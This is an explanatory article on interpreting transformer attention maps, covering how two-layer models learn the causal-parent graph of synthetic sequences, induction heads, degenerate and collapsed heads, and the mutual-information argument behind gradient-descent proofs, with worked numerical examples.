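# Reading attention maps to find causal parent tokens in transformers, and the problem of degenerate attention heads

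## Attention maps, causal parents and degenerate heads

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a passage of text, as a series of small units called tokens. Almost every large language model now in use is a transformer. The network assigns a vector of numbers to each token's position and updates those vectors layer by layer. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, and it does so by taking weighted averages. The weights form a table called an attention map, with one number for every pair of tokens.

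Readers of an attention map naturally take a large weight on a token to mean that it matters to the token attending to it. Ordinary text seldom comes with known dependencies to check this against, so some researchers generate sequences from a graph that fixes which earlier tokens each token directly depends on. These earlier tokens are its causal parents, and researchers can check whether the model's attention weights fall on them. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) trained two-layer transformers on such sequences and found that the first layer's attention weights came to match the generating graph. Other maps have no such structure. Some duplicate one another and some put nearly all their weight on the first token, and researchers loosely call both kinds degenerate.

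### How one row of a map arises

A transformer computes attention in units called attention heads. From the vector $x_i$ at position $i$, a head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query of the attending token and the key of a candidate token together give a score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} \ \text{ if } j \le i, \qquad s_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ if } j > i.$$

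Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The second case is the causal mask, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. A function called softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head uses the weights to average the value vectors:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{\ell \le i} e^{s_{i\ell}}}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

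This example uses four tokens and a head with $d_k = 4$, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$. The query of token 3 has invented dot products of 4, 2, 0 and 6 with the keys of tokens 1 to 4. Dividing them by 2 gives scores of 2, 1, 0 and 3. Token 4 has the highest score, but the mask replaces it with minus infinity because token 4 comes after token 3. The exponentials are then 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives row 3 of the map, with weights of 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 and 0. Applying the same steps to other invented scores gives the remaining rows below.

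| Attending token | to token 1 | to token 2 | to token 3 | to token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Each row sums to 1, but the columns don't have to. Column 1 adds up to 2.65 because three of the four tokens put most of their weight there. The first row always contains a single 1, whatever the model has learned, because token 1 can attend only to itself.

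Conventions differ between papers, and a reader who misses the difference will confuse a map's rows with its columns. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies softmax down the columns, so its maps are the transpose of the one above. Its mask also bars a token from attending to itself. Nichani and colleagues keep the row convention but leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

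Softmax makes the weights in each row sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token holds anything useful. This constraint matters for understanding degenerate heads.

### Where a head looks and what it passes on

A head's queries and keys determine its attention weights. These weights multiply the values, and an output matrix then determines what the head adds at position $i$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats these as two separable circuits within each head, one for where to read and one for what to move. It suggests a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention map, then run again with those maps held fixed. In the simplified, attention-only models it studies, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity was in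 the choice of where to read.

An attention map shows only the first circuit. Suppose that in the example above the value vectors of tokens 1, 2 and 3 are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The weights in row 3 then give the average (0.09, 0.24). Token 1 contributes nothing to this average, although it receives two thirds of the weight. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that a head's map can look active while the head produces almost no output, if the value vectors it averages are all close to zero.

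A layer usually contains several heads that work in parallel on the same input. The model adds their outputs to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, and the next layer takes the sum as its input. (Most transformers alternate attention layers with layers that process each position separately, but the small models in this literature often omit the latter.) This addition makes attention maps harder to interpret. After one layer, the vector at position 2 contains information about token 2 plus whatever the first layer's heads brought there from other positions, so a second-layer head that attends to position 2 may be picking up information about token 1.

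Nichani and colleagues get around this with a disentangled transformer, a design from earlier work in which each head's output is appended to the residual stream instead of added to it. With an alphabet of 10 symbols and sequences of 20 tokens, each token starts as 30 numbers, 10 for its symbol and 20 for its position. With one head per layer, that doubles to 60 after the first layer and 120 after the second. The blocks of numbers stay separate, so a researcher can tell where each came from and see which block a later head uses. Nichani and colleagues also prove that the design computes the same functions as an ordinary attention-only transformer, provided the vectors can grow in this way.

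### Three meanings of "causal"

The causal mask is based only on token order. It prevents a model that is learning to predict the next token from seeing that token in advance. It treats all earlier tokens alike, whether or not they are relevant, and "causal self-attention" just means attention with this mask.

Causal parents are defined by the process that generated the data. Nichani and colleagues define a graph over positions in which every arrow runs from an earlier token to a later one. Tokens with no incoming arrow are root tokens. For each sequence, they draw a random transition rule, a table giving the probability of each symbol after each other symbol, and then sample every non-root token from that rule given the value of its parent. In their illustration, tokens 2 and 3 both have token 1 as their parent, and token 4 has token 2. The largest attention weights in the table above fall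 on exactly those parents. Rows 2 and 3 are weak evidence that the head finds parents, because a head that always attends to the first token would produce the same rows. Only row 4 distinguishes the two explanations, because token 4's parent is not the first token.

Two tokens can also be correlated without one being the parent of the other. Tokens 2 and 3 are correlated because they share a parent, but neither depends directly on the other. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, the true parents can be recovered without an attention map, using gradients that measure how sensitive a trained model's output is to each earlier input.

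The third meaning concerns whether a given head, or the information at a given position, changes the model's output. Researchers test this by intervening on the model. In ablation, they remove or replace a component's output and measure the change in behaviour. In activation patching, they copy an internal vector from a run on one input into a run on another. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) therefore classes attention maps as observation, which can suggest a hypothesis about the model but cannot confirm it.

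Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, combine the two kinds of evidence. Their three-layer model takes three numbers, multiplies the first by the second and adds 1, then multiplies the result by the third and adds 1, all modulo 50. It has several positions for intermediate work between the question and the answer. Its attention maps show heads at the answer position with heavy weight on the third number, which suggests that the number reaches the answer position directly. To test this, Liang and Pan ran the model with a corrupted third number and patched in vectors from a correct run. Patching the intermediate positions restored none of the lost accuracy, while patching the answer position after the second layer restored all of it. The third number therefore bypasses the intermediate positions, as the maps suggested, but patching a whole vector cannot identify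 which head delivered it.

None of the three questions can be answered from an attention map alone. The map's upper triangle is empty because the designers imposed a mask before training. Only someone who already has the causal graph can tell that the large entries point to parents. An entry of 0.76 is a weight in an average, and its effect on the prediction depends on the value vector, the output matrix and every later layer. For this reason, researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain predictions at all.

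### Heads called degenerate

A degenerate head is one whose map carries little or no information of its own about the structure of the input. At least four different things go by that description:

- Several heads learn the same map and leave some parents with hardly any attention, which Cheng and colleagues call head collapse.
- A head puts most of its weight on an attention sink, a token, usually the first, that draws large weights whatever it says; if the head also adds almost nothing to the residual stream, it is dormant on that input.
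- A head spreads its weight almost evenly, so that every entry in row $i$ is close to $1/i$ and the output is a plain average.
- A head's weights lock onto a single position while training becomes unstable, a failure known as entropy collapse.

None of these shapes proves that a head is useless. Two heads with identical maps may have different value matrices and pass on different information. Near-uniform heads are common in early layers, and since early layers tend to matter, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose not to count such heads as inactive. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) also found uniform maps mostly in the lower layers of Google's small language model Gemma-3-4B, and interpreted them as broad mixing of context. The paper sorted maps by appearance into first-token, diagonal, uniform and random. In a diagonal head, each token attends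 to itself, so the head brings in nothing from other positions.

They also noticed that heads seemed to keep the same pattern from one input to the next. When every training sequence comes from the same graph, a head that has learned the graph perfectly will show the same map every time, so constancy alone doesn't show that a head is degenerate.

Entropy collapse needs a longer explanation, because it belongs to training and because its symptom looks like success. Entropy measures how widely a row spreads its weight:

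$$\mathrm{Ent}(A_i) = -\sum_{j} A_{ij} \log A_{ij}.$$

Row 3 of the example has an entropy of 0.83. The maximum is 1.10, for three equal weights, and the minimum is 0, for a row with all its weight on one token. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2023) tracked attention entropy through training in models for images, speech, translation and text. Very low entropy tended to occur together with unstable training, in which the loss oscillated or diverged.

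To test whether low attention entropy causes unstable training, they multiplied an image model's attention scores by ten partway through training, forcing the attention weights to concentrate. At epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, entropy fell to near zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, though it ended with lower accuracy than an undisturbed run. Concentration can therefore trigger instability, but the damage depends on when it happens. Their remedy rescales the weight matrices so that their size cannot grow unchecked. All eight training configurations for a standard image model converged with the remedy, whereas seven had diverged without it. Because the remedy acts on every linear layer, its success does not show that attention entropy alone was the cause.

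For one token to take nearly all the weight, the scores must first spread apart. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) gives the minimum: if one of $N$ visible tokens receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight, the gap between the highest and lowest score is at least

$$\log \frac{(N-1)(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}.$$

For one token to receive 99% of the weight, the gap must be at least 5.7 with four visible tokens and 9.2 with a hundred. Another concern in that paper is that heads in upper layers may sharpen before the residual stream beneath them has matured.

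The same arithmetic applies to a head that has correctly found a single parent and puts 99% of its weight there, so entropy can't be used to distinguish the two cases. Researchers disagree about whether to prevent low entropy. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) cites some work that treats it as a cause of instability and other work that designs attention to preserve it. When the causal graph is known, one can at least check whether the token that received the weight is the true parent.

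Entropy collapse is also distinct from rank collapse, in which the vectors at all positions become the same. Zhai and colleagues associate rank collapse with vanishing gradients and entropy collapse with large gradients, but *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) cites theoretical work in which the two kinds of collapse are compatible.

"Degenerate" also has technical uses unrelated to a head's map being empty. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses it to describe the loss landscape, roughly how far a model's parameters can change without changing its error. The word can also mean that different circuits do the same job, which Kadem and Zheng discuss as redundancy. Removing either of two such components changes little, but removing both changes a great deal. Both components may have informative maps, and those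 maps may look different.

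## Building a test with known parents, and what each layer should show

When the generating graph is known, a researcher can work out what a correct attention map would look like before training a model. Nichani and colleagues designed their task for this purpose. The model receives $T$ tokens drawn from an alphabet of $S$ symbols and must predict the next one. All of the training data follow a single graph, in which each token has at most one parent.

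### Generating the sequences

The procedure for one sequence has four steps:

1. Draw the random transition table, a matrix $\pi$ with one row for each symbol that a parent can have.
2. Fill positions 1 to $T-1$ in order. Draw each root token from the stationary distribution of $\pi$, the symbol frequencies that $\pi$ settles into in the long run. Draw every other token from the row of $\pi$ for its parent's symbol.
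3. Draw the last token, $s_T$, uniformly from the alphabet.
4. Draw the target, $s_{T+1}$, from the row of $\pi$ for $s_T$.

Root tokens come from the stationary distribution, so all positions before the last have the same symbol frequencies, and a model can't identify the roots by counting symbols. Step 3 draws the last token uniformly, so the model is tested on rare symbols as often as common ones. This draw doesn't depend on any earlier token, so the last token is also a root.

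The target's parent is always the last token, so the model doesn't have to search for it. It still has to identify which earlier tokens are parents of which, because only parent-child pairs contain information about this sequence's $\pi$.

That need would disappear if every sequence used the same matrix, because a model could then store the matrix in its weights and predict from the last token alone. In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each token's parent is the token before it. They used between 1 and 10,000 different matrices for training and tested on new ones. With few matrices, the larger models memorised them, and their attention was uniform over the whole context. With many matrices and vectors longer than about 32 numbers, the models learned to estimate unseen matrices and structured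 attention appeared. A flat map may therefore result from too little variety in the data. Lepage and colleagues also found that keeping one matrix and shuffling the names of the symbols for each sequence worked about as well as drawing a new matrix every time.

*Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) also varies the graph. The lag, which is the distance from a token back to its parent, changes between sequences, and the models then need a third layer.

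### Choosing the graph, the data and the model

A good test graph rules out simpler explanations for an attention map that appears to match it. Nichani and colleagues' main example is a graph of pairs, in which each even-numbered token's parent is the token just before it and the odd-numbered tokens are roots. This imitates a prompt that alternates inputs and outputs of an unknown function. A head that always attends to the previous token would also attend to every parent in this graph, and only its root rows would look wrong. Random graphs are a harder test because the distance between a token and its parent varies. Nichani and colleagues generate them by making each position a root with probability 1/2 and otherwise picking its parent uniformly from the earlier positions.

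If the lag between a token and its parent differs from token to token, the model needs absolute position encodings. A head whose scores depend only on the distance between two tokens can only learn to use the same lag at every position.

The graph also affects how much information one sequence contains about $\pi$. If every token had token 1 as its parent, a sequence would contain many examples of one row of $\pi$ and none of the others. Nichani and colleagues account for this with an effective sequence length, which is $T$ divided by the largest number of leaves (tokens without children) in any one tree of the graph.

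They draw each row of $\pi$ from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the lists are. At $\alpha = 1$ all lists are equally likely, while a smaller $\alpha$ tends to concentrate the probability on a few symbols. The effect is easiest to see in two tokens whose parents are different tokens with the same symbol. If the two tokens are independent draws from the same row, the probability that they agree, averaged over the prior, is

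$$\frac{\alpha+1}{S\alpha+1}.$$

With 10 symbols, this is 0.55 at $\alpha = 0.1$, the value used in the single-parent experiments, and 0.18 at $\alpha = 1$. If the parents had no influence and all symbols were equally common, it would be 0.10. A small $\alpha$ therefore makes a single earlier example a good guide, which helps when sequences are short.

With twenty tokens over ten symbols, the graph of pairs has only nine complete pairs before the last token. If all symbols are equally common, the last token's symbol is missing from the nine parents with probability $0.9^9$, or 39%, and uneven frequencies raise that figure. In those sequences the model has no example of what follows that symbol, however well it has learned the graph. Its loss can't come near that of a predictor that is given $\pi$, so a high loss is weak evidence that the model missed the parents. It is fairer to compare the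 model with a predictor that is given the graph and counts transitions in the same sequence. Longer sequences reduce the problem, but their attention maps are harder to read by eye. The theory of Nichani and colleagues assumes that $T$ is much larger than $S$, and Lepage and colleagues use 1,000 tokens for 30 symbols.

The remaining choice is between a disentangled and a standard transformer. A disentangled transformer has readable weights, but each layer with $m$ heads multiplies the length of its vectors by $m+1$. Three layers of three heads would turn a vector of 30 numbers into one of 1,920.

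A standard transformer is closer to the models people want to understand, and small experiments suggest that choosing a standard or a disentangled transformer makes little difference to what the model learns. D'Angelo and colleagues found similar attention maps in their hand-built disentangled model and in trained standard ones. The 2026 paper *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* reports that, on a related task, both kinds of model recovered the constructed solution in their predictions and attention patterns.

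Depth matters more. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* found that raw attention reflected the data's structure much more accurately in one-layer transformers than in deeper ones. That is a reason to use as few layers as the task allows, two in this case.

### What the two layers compute

Nichani and colleagues wrote down weights that solve the task and then checked whether training arrives at them. In their construction, the first layer ignores the symbols and scores pairs of positions. Writing $p(i)$ for the parent of token $i$, the score is

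$$s_{ij} = \beta_1 \ \text{ if } j = p(i), \qquad s_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

If $\beta_1$ is large, softmax puts almost all of the attention weight in row $i$ on the parent. The head then copies the parent's symbol and position into a new block of the vector at position $i$. After this layer, every non-root position holds both its own symbol and its parent's symbol.

Some spread in the map is normal when $\beta_1$ is finite, and the spread grows along the sequence because later rows divide attention among more tokens. At $\beta_1 = 5$, the parent's weight is 0.99 in row 2 and 0.89 in row 20.

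For a root token, no position gets the score $\beta_1$, so all the scores in its row are 0 and softmax gives each visible token, including the root itself, a weight of $1/i$.

In the second layer, the last token compares its own symbol with the parent's symbol stored at every position. A match scores $\beta_2$ and a mismatch scores 0. With a large $\beta_2$, the last token attends equally to all tokens whose parent has the same symbol as itself. The layer averages those tokens, and the output matrix reads their own symbols from the average. The prediction is therefore a ratio of two counts:

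$$\hat\pi(s' \mid s_T) = \frac{\text{number of tokens with symbol } s' \text{ whose parent has symbol } s_T}{\text{number of tokens whose parent has symbol } s_T}.$$

The search depends on information from the first layer. Before that layer runs, each position holds only its own symbol, so attention from the last token cannot single out the positions with a matching parent.

### The six-token graph

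The illustration from Nichani and colleagues that served as an example earlier (tokens 2 and 3 depend on token 1, and token 4 on token 2) has six tokens in full. Token 5 has token 3 as its parent, and token 6 is a root. With a large $\beta_1$, the first layer's map should look like this:

| Attending token | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 | to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (root) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
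| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 (root) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The flat row for token 6 is correct because token 6 is independent of the other five, so the head has no parent to find. The same flat row for token 4 would be a fault. However, a flat root row isn't evidence of learning, because Nichani and colleagues initialize all weights to zero, so every row is flat before training.

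This map is the same for any symbols, but the second layer's map depends on them. Suppose the six tokens are A, B, B, C, A and B. Token 6 is a B, so it attends to tokens whose parent is a B.

| Token | Its symbol | Symbol copied by layer 1 | Match with B | Layer-2 weight, large $\beta_2$ | Layer-2 weight, $\beta_2 = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A (its own) | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 2 | B | A | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
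| 3 | B | A | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 4 | C | B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.476 |
| 5 | A | B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.476 |
| 6 | B | a mixture, half of it B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.039 |

With a large $\beta_2$, token 6 divides its attention between tokens 4 and 5. Token 4 is a C and token 5 is an A, so the model predicts A and C with probability 1/2 each. With $\beta_2 = 5$, the prediction is 0.48 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.48 for C.

Tokens 4 and 5 are not parents of any token. Token 6 has no parent. It is the target's parent, but it gets no weight when $\beta_2$ is large. Scoring this map against the graph would therefore count a model that works as intended as a total failure. Averaging the second layer's map over many sequences doesn't help, because it blends rows that attend to different positions.

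The construction has a small flaw in short sequences. If token 6 were an A, the tokens with a matching parent would be 2 and 3, both B, so counting them would give B a probability of 1. But the mask forces token 1 to attend to itself in the first layer, so token 1 looks like a token whose parent is an A. The second layer then divides its weight among tokens 1, 2 and 3, and the prediction becomes 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. Nichani and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their version for several parents, but note that such early roots are a vanishing fraction of the tokens in typical sequences.

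### What the trained model learned

Nichani and colleagues trained a disentangled transformer with two layers and one head per layer on the graph of pairs, with 10 symbols and 20 tokens. Training ran for $2^{17}$ steps (131,072) in batches of 1,024 sequences, or about 134 million sequences in all. (Anyone repeating the experiment will notice that the main text gives an initial learning rate of 1 and the appendix gives 0.3.)

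Three blocks of weights grew and the rest stayed small:

- In the first layer's 30-by-30 attention matrix, the 20-by-20 block that compares positions with positions converged to the adjacency matrix of the graph, a table with a 1 for every arrow and 0 elsewhere.
- In the second layer's 60-by-60 matrix, the 10-by-10 block that compares a token's own symbol with a copied parent symbol converged to the identity matrix, so each symbol matches only itself.
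- In the 10-by-120 output matrix, the 10-by-10 block that reads symbols from the second layer's average also converged to the identity matrix.

These blocks contain 600 of the model's 5,700 weights, and only the first block is related to the graph. The same pattern appeared in training on a chain and on a random graph. Weights are better evidence than a few attention maps because they determine the map for every input. The blocks involving symbols stayed small in the first layer, so that layer's attention depends on position alone.

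The experiment also trained all the weights, whereas the accompanying proof that gradient descent finds this solution fixes the unused blocks at zero and trains only the two attention blocks.

A standard transformer gave a similar result with one difference. It had vectors of 30 numbers, fixed random vectors for symbols and positions, and an extra layer that processes each position separately. Nichani and colleagues averaged its first-layer map over 1,024 sequences and found it approximately equal to the adjacency matrix. On a random graph, however, the tokens without parents seemed to attend to the first token instead of spreading their weight evenly. The researchers call this peculiar and don't explain it. A model can therefore learn the parents without having the flat root row expected from the construction.

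A standard model may also need room in its vectors, because the copied parent has to share space with the token itself. When Lepage and colleagues gave the symbols new random vectors in every sequence, the usual attention pattern stopped forming. They suspected that merging two tokens in the first layer destroyed information, so they appended a block of zeros to each vector and enlarged the network. The new model could handle alphabets more than twice as large as the one it had trained on. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show that the extra space caused the improvement.

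### Lag 1 and the ordinary induction head

If every token's parent is the token just before it, the graph is a chain and the first layer attends one step back. The two layers then form an ordinary induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current token and reads what followed them. If a sequence contains A B and later A C, and ends in A, the second layer attends to B and C and predicts each with probability 1/2.

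*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studies this case in standard attention-only transformers, with two or three symbols and $\alpha = 1$. By the end of training, each token in the first layer attended to the previous token. In the second layer, a final token with symbol 2 attended to the tokens that had followed earlier 2s. A one-layer model never reached the right solution. Edelman and colleagues also warn that the second layer's map can look very different while the first layer is still changing, even if the second layer's own weights are nearly final, so the first layer has to be read before the second.

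Exact counting isn't quite the best prediction, because a symbol that hasn't yet followed B in a short sequence may still do so. Under a Dirichlet prior, the best estimate for a chain adds $\alpha$ to every count (ignoring the little that the first token reveals about $\pi$). In the six-token example, B has one A and one C among its children. With $\alpha = 1$, the same formula gives 2/5 for A, 1/5 for B and 2/5 for C, whereas plain counting gives B a probability of 0.

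Attention can produce this kind of correction in two ways. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) worked out both in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, for chains in which a token may depend on several predecessors. In the first, $\beta_2$ is finite, so tokens with the wrong parent keep a little weight, as in the last column of the table above, and the prediction moves towards the overall symbol frequencies. The second requires a special token at the start of every sequence. If its value is an even mixture of all symbols, attention to it adds the same amount to every count.

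To give the corrected prediction exactly in the six-token example, that special token would need a weight of 3/5, and tokens 4 and 5 would need 1/5 each. Most of the second layer's attention would then fall on a token that carries no information about the sequence, but the prediction would improve. When D'Angelo and colleagues trained models with such a token, the predictions matched the best possible ones under independent Dirichlet priors. Models trained without it relied on partial matches instead.

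## Why training moves attention to the parents, and when it does not

Nichani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, gradient descent starting from a flat first-layer map finds the two-layer solution described above. The proof relies on the fact that, at the start of training, the gradient on each first-layer score measures how much information one token carries about another.

### What the gradient measures

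The simplified model trains only the first layer's scores between positions and the second layer's scores between symbols. All first-layer scores start at zero. In the second layer, two matching symbols start with a small positive score, $\beta_0$. Training updates the first layer alone, then the second layer alone.

At the start of training, the second layer's attention is almost flat, so the model predicts roughly the overall symbol frequencies of the sequence. Suppose training slightly raises the score from token $i$ to token $j$. Position $i$ then stores a little more of token $j$'s symbol. When that symbol matches the last token, the second layer gives position $i$ slightly more weight, and the prediction shifts towards token $i$'s own symbol. This lowers the loss if token $i$'s symbol tends to follow token $j$'s symbol under the sequence's transition table $\pi$. The gradient therefore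 favours pairs of positions whose symbols look like a parent and its child.

For long sequences, the strength of this signal is approximately

$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s' \mid s)}{\mu_\pi(s')}\, P(\text{token } j = s,\ \text{token } i = s')\right] - 1,$$

where $\mu_\pi(s')$ is the long-run frequency of symbol $s'$. The fraction compares how often $s'$ follows $s$ with how often $s'$ occurs at all. If tokens $i$ and $j$ are independent, the fraction averages to 1 and $g_{ij}$ is 0.

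If token $j$ is the parent of token $i$, then $g_{ij}$ equals their chi-squared mutual information, which for two variables $Y$ and $Z$ is

$$I_{\chi^2}(Y;Z) = \sum_{y,z} \frac{P(y,z)^2}{P(y)\,P(z)} - 1.$$

It is 0 when the variables are independent. The more familiar mutual information also measures departure from independence, but it uses a logarithm and is expressed in bits.

### Why the parent wins

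If $W$ is related to $Z$ only through $Y$, then $W$ can't carry more information about $Z$ than $Y$ does. This is the data processing inequality. When every token has at most one parent, any earlier token is related to token $i$ only through $i$'s parent, so no earlier token can carry more information about token $i$ than the parent does.

$g_{ij}$ is a mutual information only when $j$ is the parent of $i$. For any other $j$, Nichani and colleagues show that $g_{ij}$ is at most the average of the mutual information between $i$ and its parent and that between $i$ and $j$. The second is smaller, so the parent has the largest entry.

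A small example gives the numbers. There are two symbols. In half of the sequences a child takes its parent's symbol with probability 0.9, and in the other half it takes the opposite symbol with probability 0.9. For token 4 in the six-token graph from earlier, $g$ has these values:

| Candidate | Relation to token 4 | $g$, copying sequences | $g$, reversing sequences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
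| Token 1 | grandparent | 0.51 | -0.51 | 0 |
| Token 2 | parent | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Token 3 | parent's sibling | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Token 4 | itself | 0.80 | -0.80 | 0 |

If all sequences were of the copying kind, training would push token 4 to attend to itself (0.80) more strongly than to its parent (0.64). The proof avoids this by assuming that the random tables average to a uniform one, so no transition is favoured across the whole training set.

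### From the largest entry to a concentrated row

Gradient descent changes the score from $i$ to $j$ by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\beta_0}{ST}\, A_{ij}\Big(g_{ij} - \sum_{k \le i} A_{ik}\, g_{ik}\Big),$$

apart from an error that shrinks as the effective sequence length grows. Here $A_{ij}$ is the current attention weight. A score rises if its $g$ is above the row's weighted average and falls if it is below.

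Token 4 starts with a weight of 1/4 on each candidate, which makes the average 0.26. The scores for tokens 2 and 3 both rise at first, and the average rises as weight moves to them. Once the average passes 0.41, the score for token 3 falls and only the score for token 2, the parent, keeps rising. A map from early in training can therefore show extra weight on a token that isn't a parent, even if training is going well.

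For a root token every $g_{ij}$ with an earlier token is 0, so its row stays close to flat.

At the end of the first stage, every token with a parent gives that parent an attention weight of at least $1 - O(1/T)$, where $T$ is the sequence length and the constant in $O(1/T)$ depends on the alphabet and on how informative the transitions are. The second stage raises the score for matching symbols until the loss is close to its minimum.

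The guarantee is of little use for short sequences because the constant could be large. When Nichani and colleagues trained models on 20 random graphs with 20 tokens and 3 symbols, the average weight on the parent was 0.84, well short of 1 but far above what a flat map would give.

### What the proof assumes

Several conditions do real work in the argument:

- **One parent at most.** The graph must consist of separate trees, or the data processing inequality doesn't single out the parent.
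- **Known order.** The mask hides later tokens. Without it, a token's child could be as informative as its parent.
- **Noisy but informative transitions.** Every symbol must be able to follow every other with some minimum probability. If children copied their parents perfectly, a grandparent would be as informative as a parent. The rows of $\pi$ must also differ from one another, since otherwise the parent's symbol would make no difference.
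- **Staged training.** The second layer already has a slight preference for matching symbols when the first layer starts to learn. The factor $\beta_0$ in the update shows why this matters: at $\beta_0 = 0$ the first layer would get no signal.
- **Unlimited data and long sequences.** The proof uses the exact average loss over all possible sequences, and an effective sequence length that is large compared with the alphabet.

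Removing the unused weights seems to be a mild simplification. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) used 19 combined parameters to describe how a model trained on a related task. Three of them grew large and together formed an induction head. Training with only those three gave similar dynamics, and the induction head formed slightly earlier.

### The Chow-Liu algorithm

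Statisticians have used the same principle since 1968. The Chow-Liu algorithm calculates the mutual information between every pair of variables and picks the tree whose links have the largest total mutual information. The original algorithm finds the links but not their directions. If the order of the variables is known, the algorithm can simply link each token to the earlier token with the highest mutual information, or call the token a root if all the values are zero. Nichani and colleagues point out that the first stage of training works like this procedure.

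The mutual information has to be measured within sequences that share a table. In the two-symbol example, a parent and child agree 90% of the time in half of the sequences and 10% of the time in the other half. If all the sequences are pooled, the parent and child agree half the time and appear independent. This problem does not affect the transformer, because its loss on each sequence depends on that sequence's transitions.

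### Where a rule based on pairs fails

When a token has two parents, its relationship to each one separately can be misleading. Suppose a child is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, so it is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Knowing one bit leaves the child equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each parent has zero mutual information with the child, even though the two together determine it. A rule that tests one pair of tokens at a time would classify this child as a root.

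In the second example, $a$ and $b$ are independent fair bits. The child copies $a$ with probability 0.8 and $b$ with probability 0.2. Another earlier token, $c$, copies $a$ correctly 90% of the time but has no influence on the child.

| Earlier token | True parent? | Agrees with the child | Mutual information (bits) | Added information once $a$ is known (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | yes | 90% | 0.53 | none left |
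| $c$ | no | 82% | 0.32 | 0 |
| $b$ | yes | 60% | 0.03 | 0.11 |

A rule that picked the two most informative tokens would choose $a$ and $c$ and miss $b$. The chi-squared version gives the same ranking, with values of 0.64, 0.41 and 0.04. The last column shows that once $a$ is known, $c$ adds nothing and $b$ still adds something, so a rule that chose its second parent after accounting for the first would be correct. That rule fails on the exclusive-or, because neither parent is informative on its own and the rule has no basis for choosing the first one.

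These examples show the limits of rules that score tokens in pairs. A trained transformer might still succeed on the same data, because the gradient resembles a pairwise score only while attention is nearly flat, at the start of training. Once some heads have learned a parent, the gradient on the other heads depends on what the model already predicts. Random noise in training can also move a model away from a point where the average gradient is zero.

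Nichani and colleagues trained models on graphs with two or three parents per token, and each head learned a different parent. But their transition tables were random, so each parent was usually informative by itself, and the experiment provides little evidence about the exclusive-or case. They left the theory for several parents open because it has to explain how heads that start out alike come to differ. Cheng and colleagues address that problem with a training objective designed to separate the heads.

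### Plateaus and sudden changes

In their 2024 work on chains, Edelman and colleagues also followed the attention maps through training. The models first predicted all symbols with equal probability, then in proportion to each symbol's frequency in the sequence so far, and finally by using the transitions from one symbol to the next. The second stage was a long plateau, and the change to the third was abrupt. For a fixed input, the attention maps changed from flat to the induction-head pattern described earlier.

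Their analysis of a simplified model also covers a step that the staged proof leaves out. When training starts from uniform weights, the first gradient step gives the second layer a preference for matching symbols but gives the first layer no useful information about lag 1. Lag 1 becomes dominant only at the second step. The second layer therefore has to begin learning before the first layer can find the parents, which is why Nichani and colleagues had to start with a positive $\beta_0$. The evidence for this order was less clear in full transformers.

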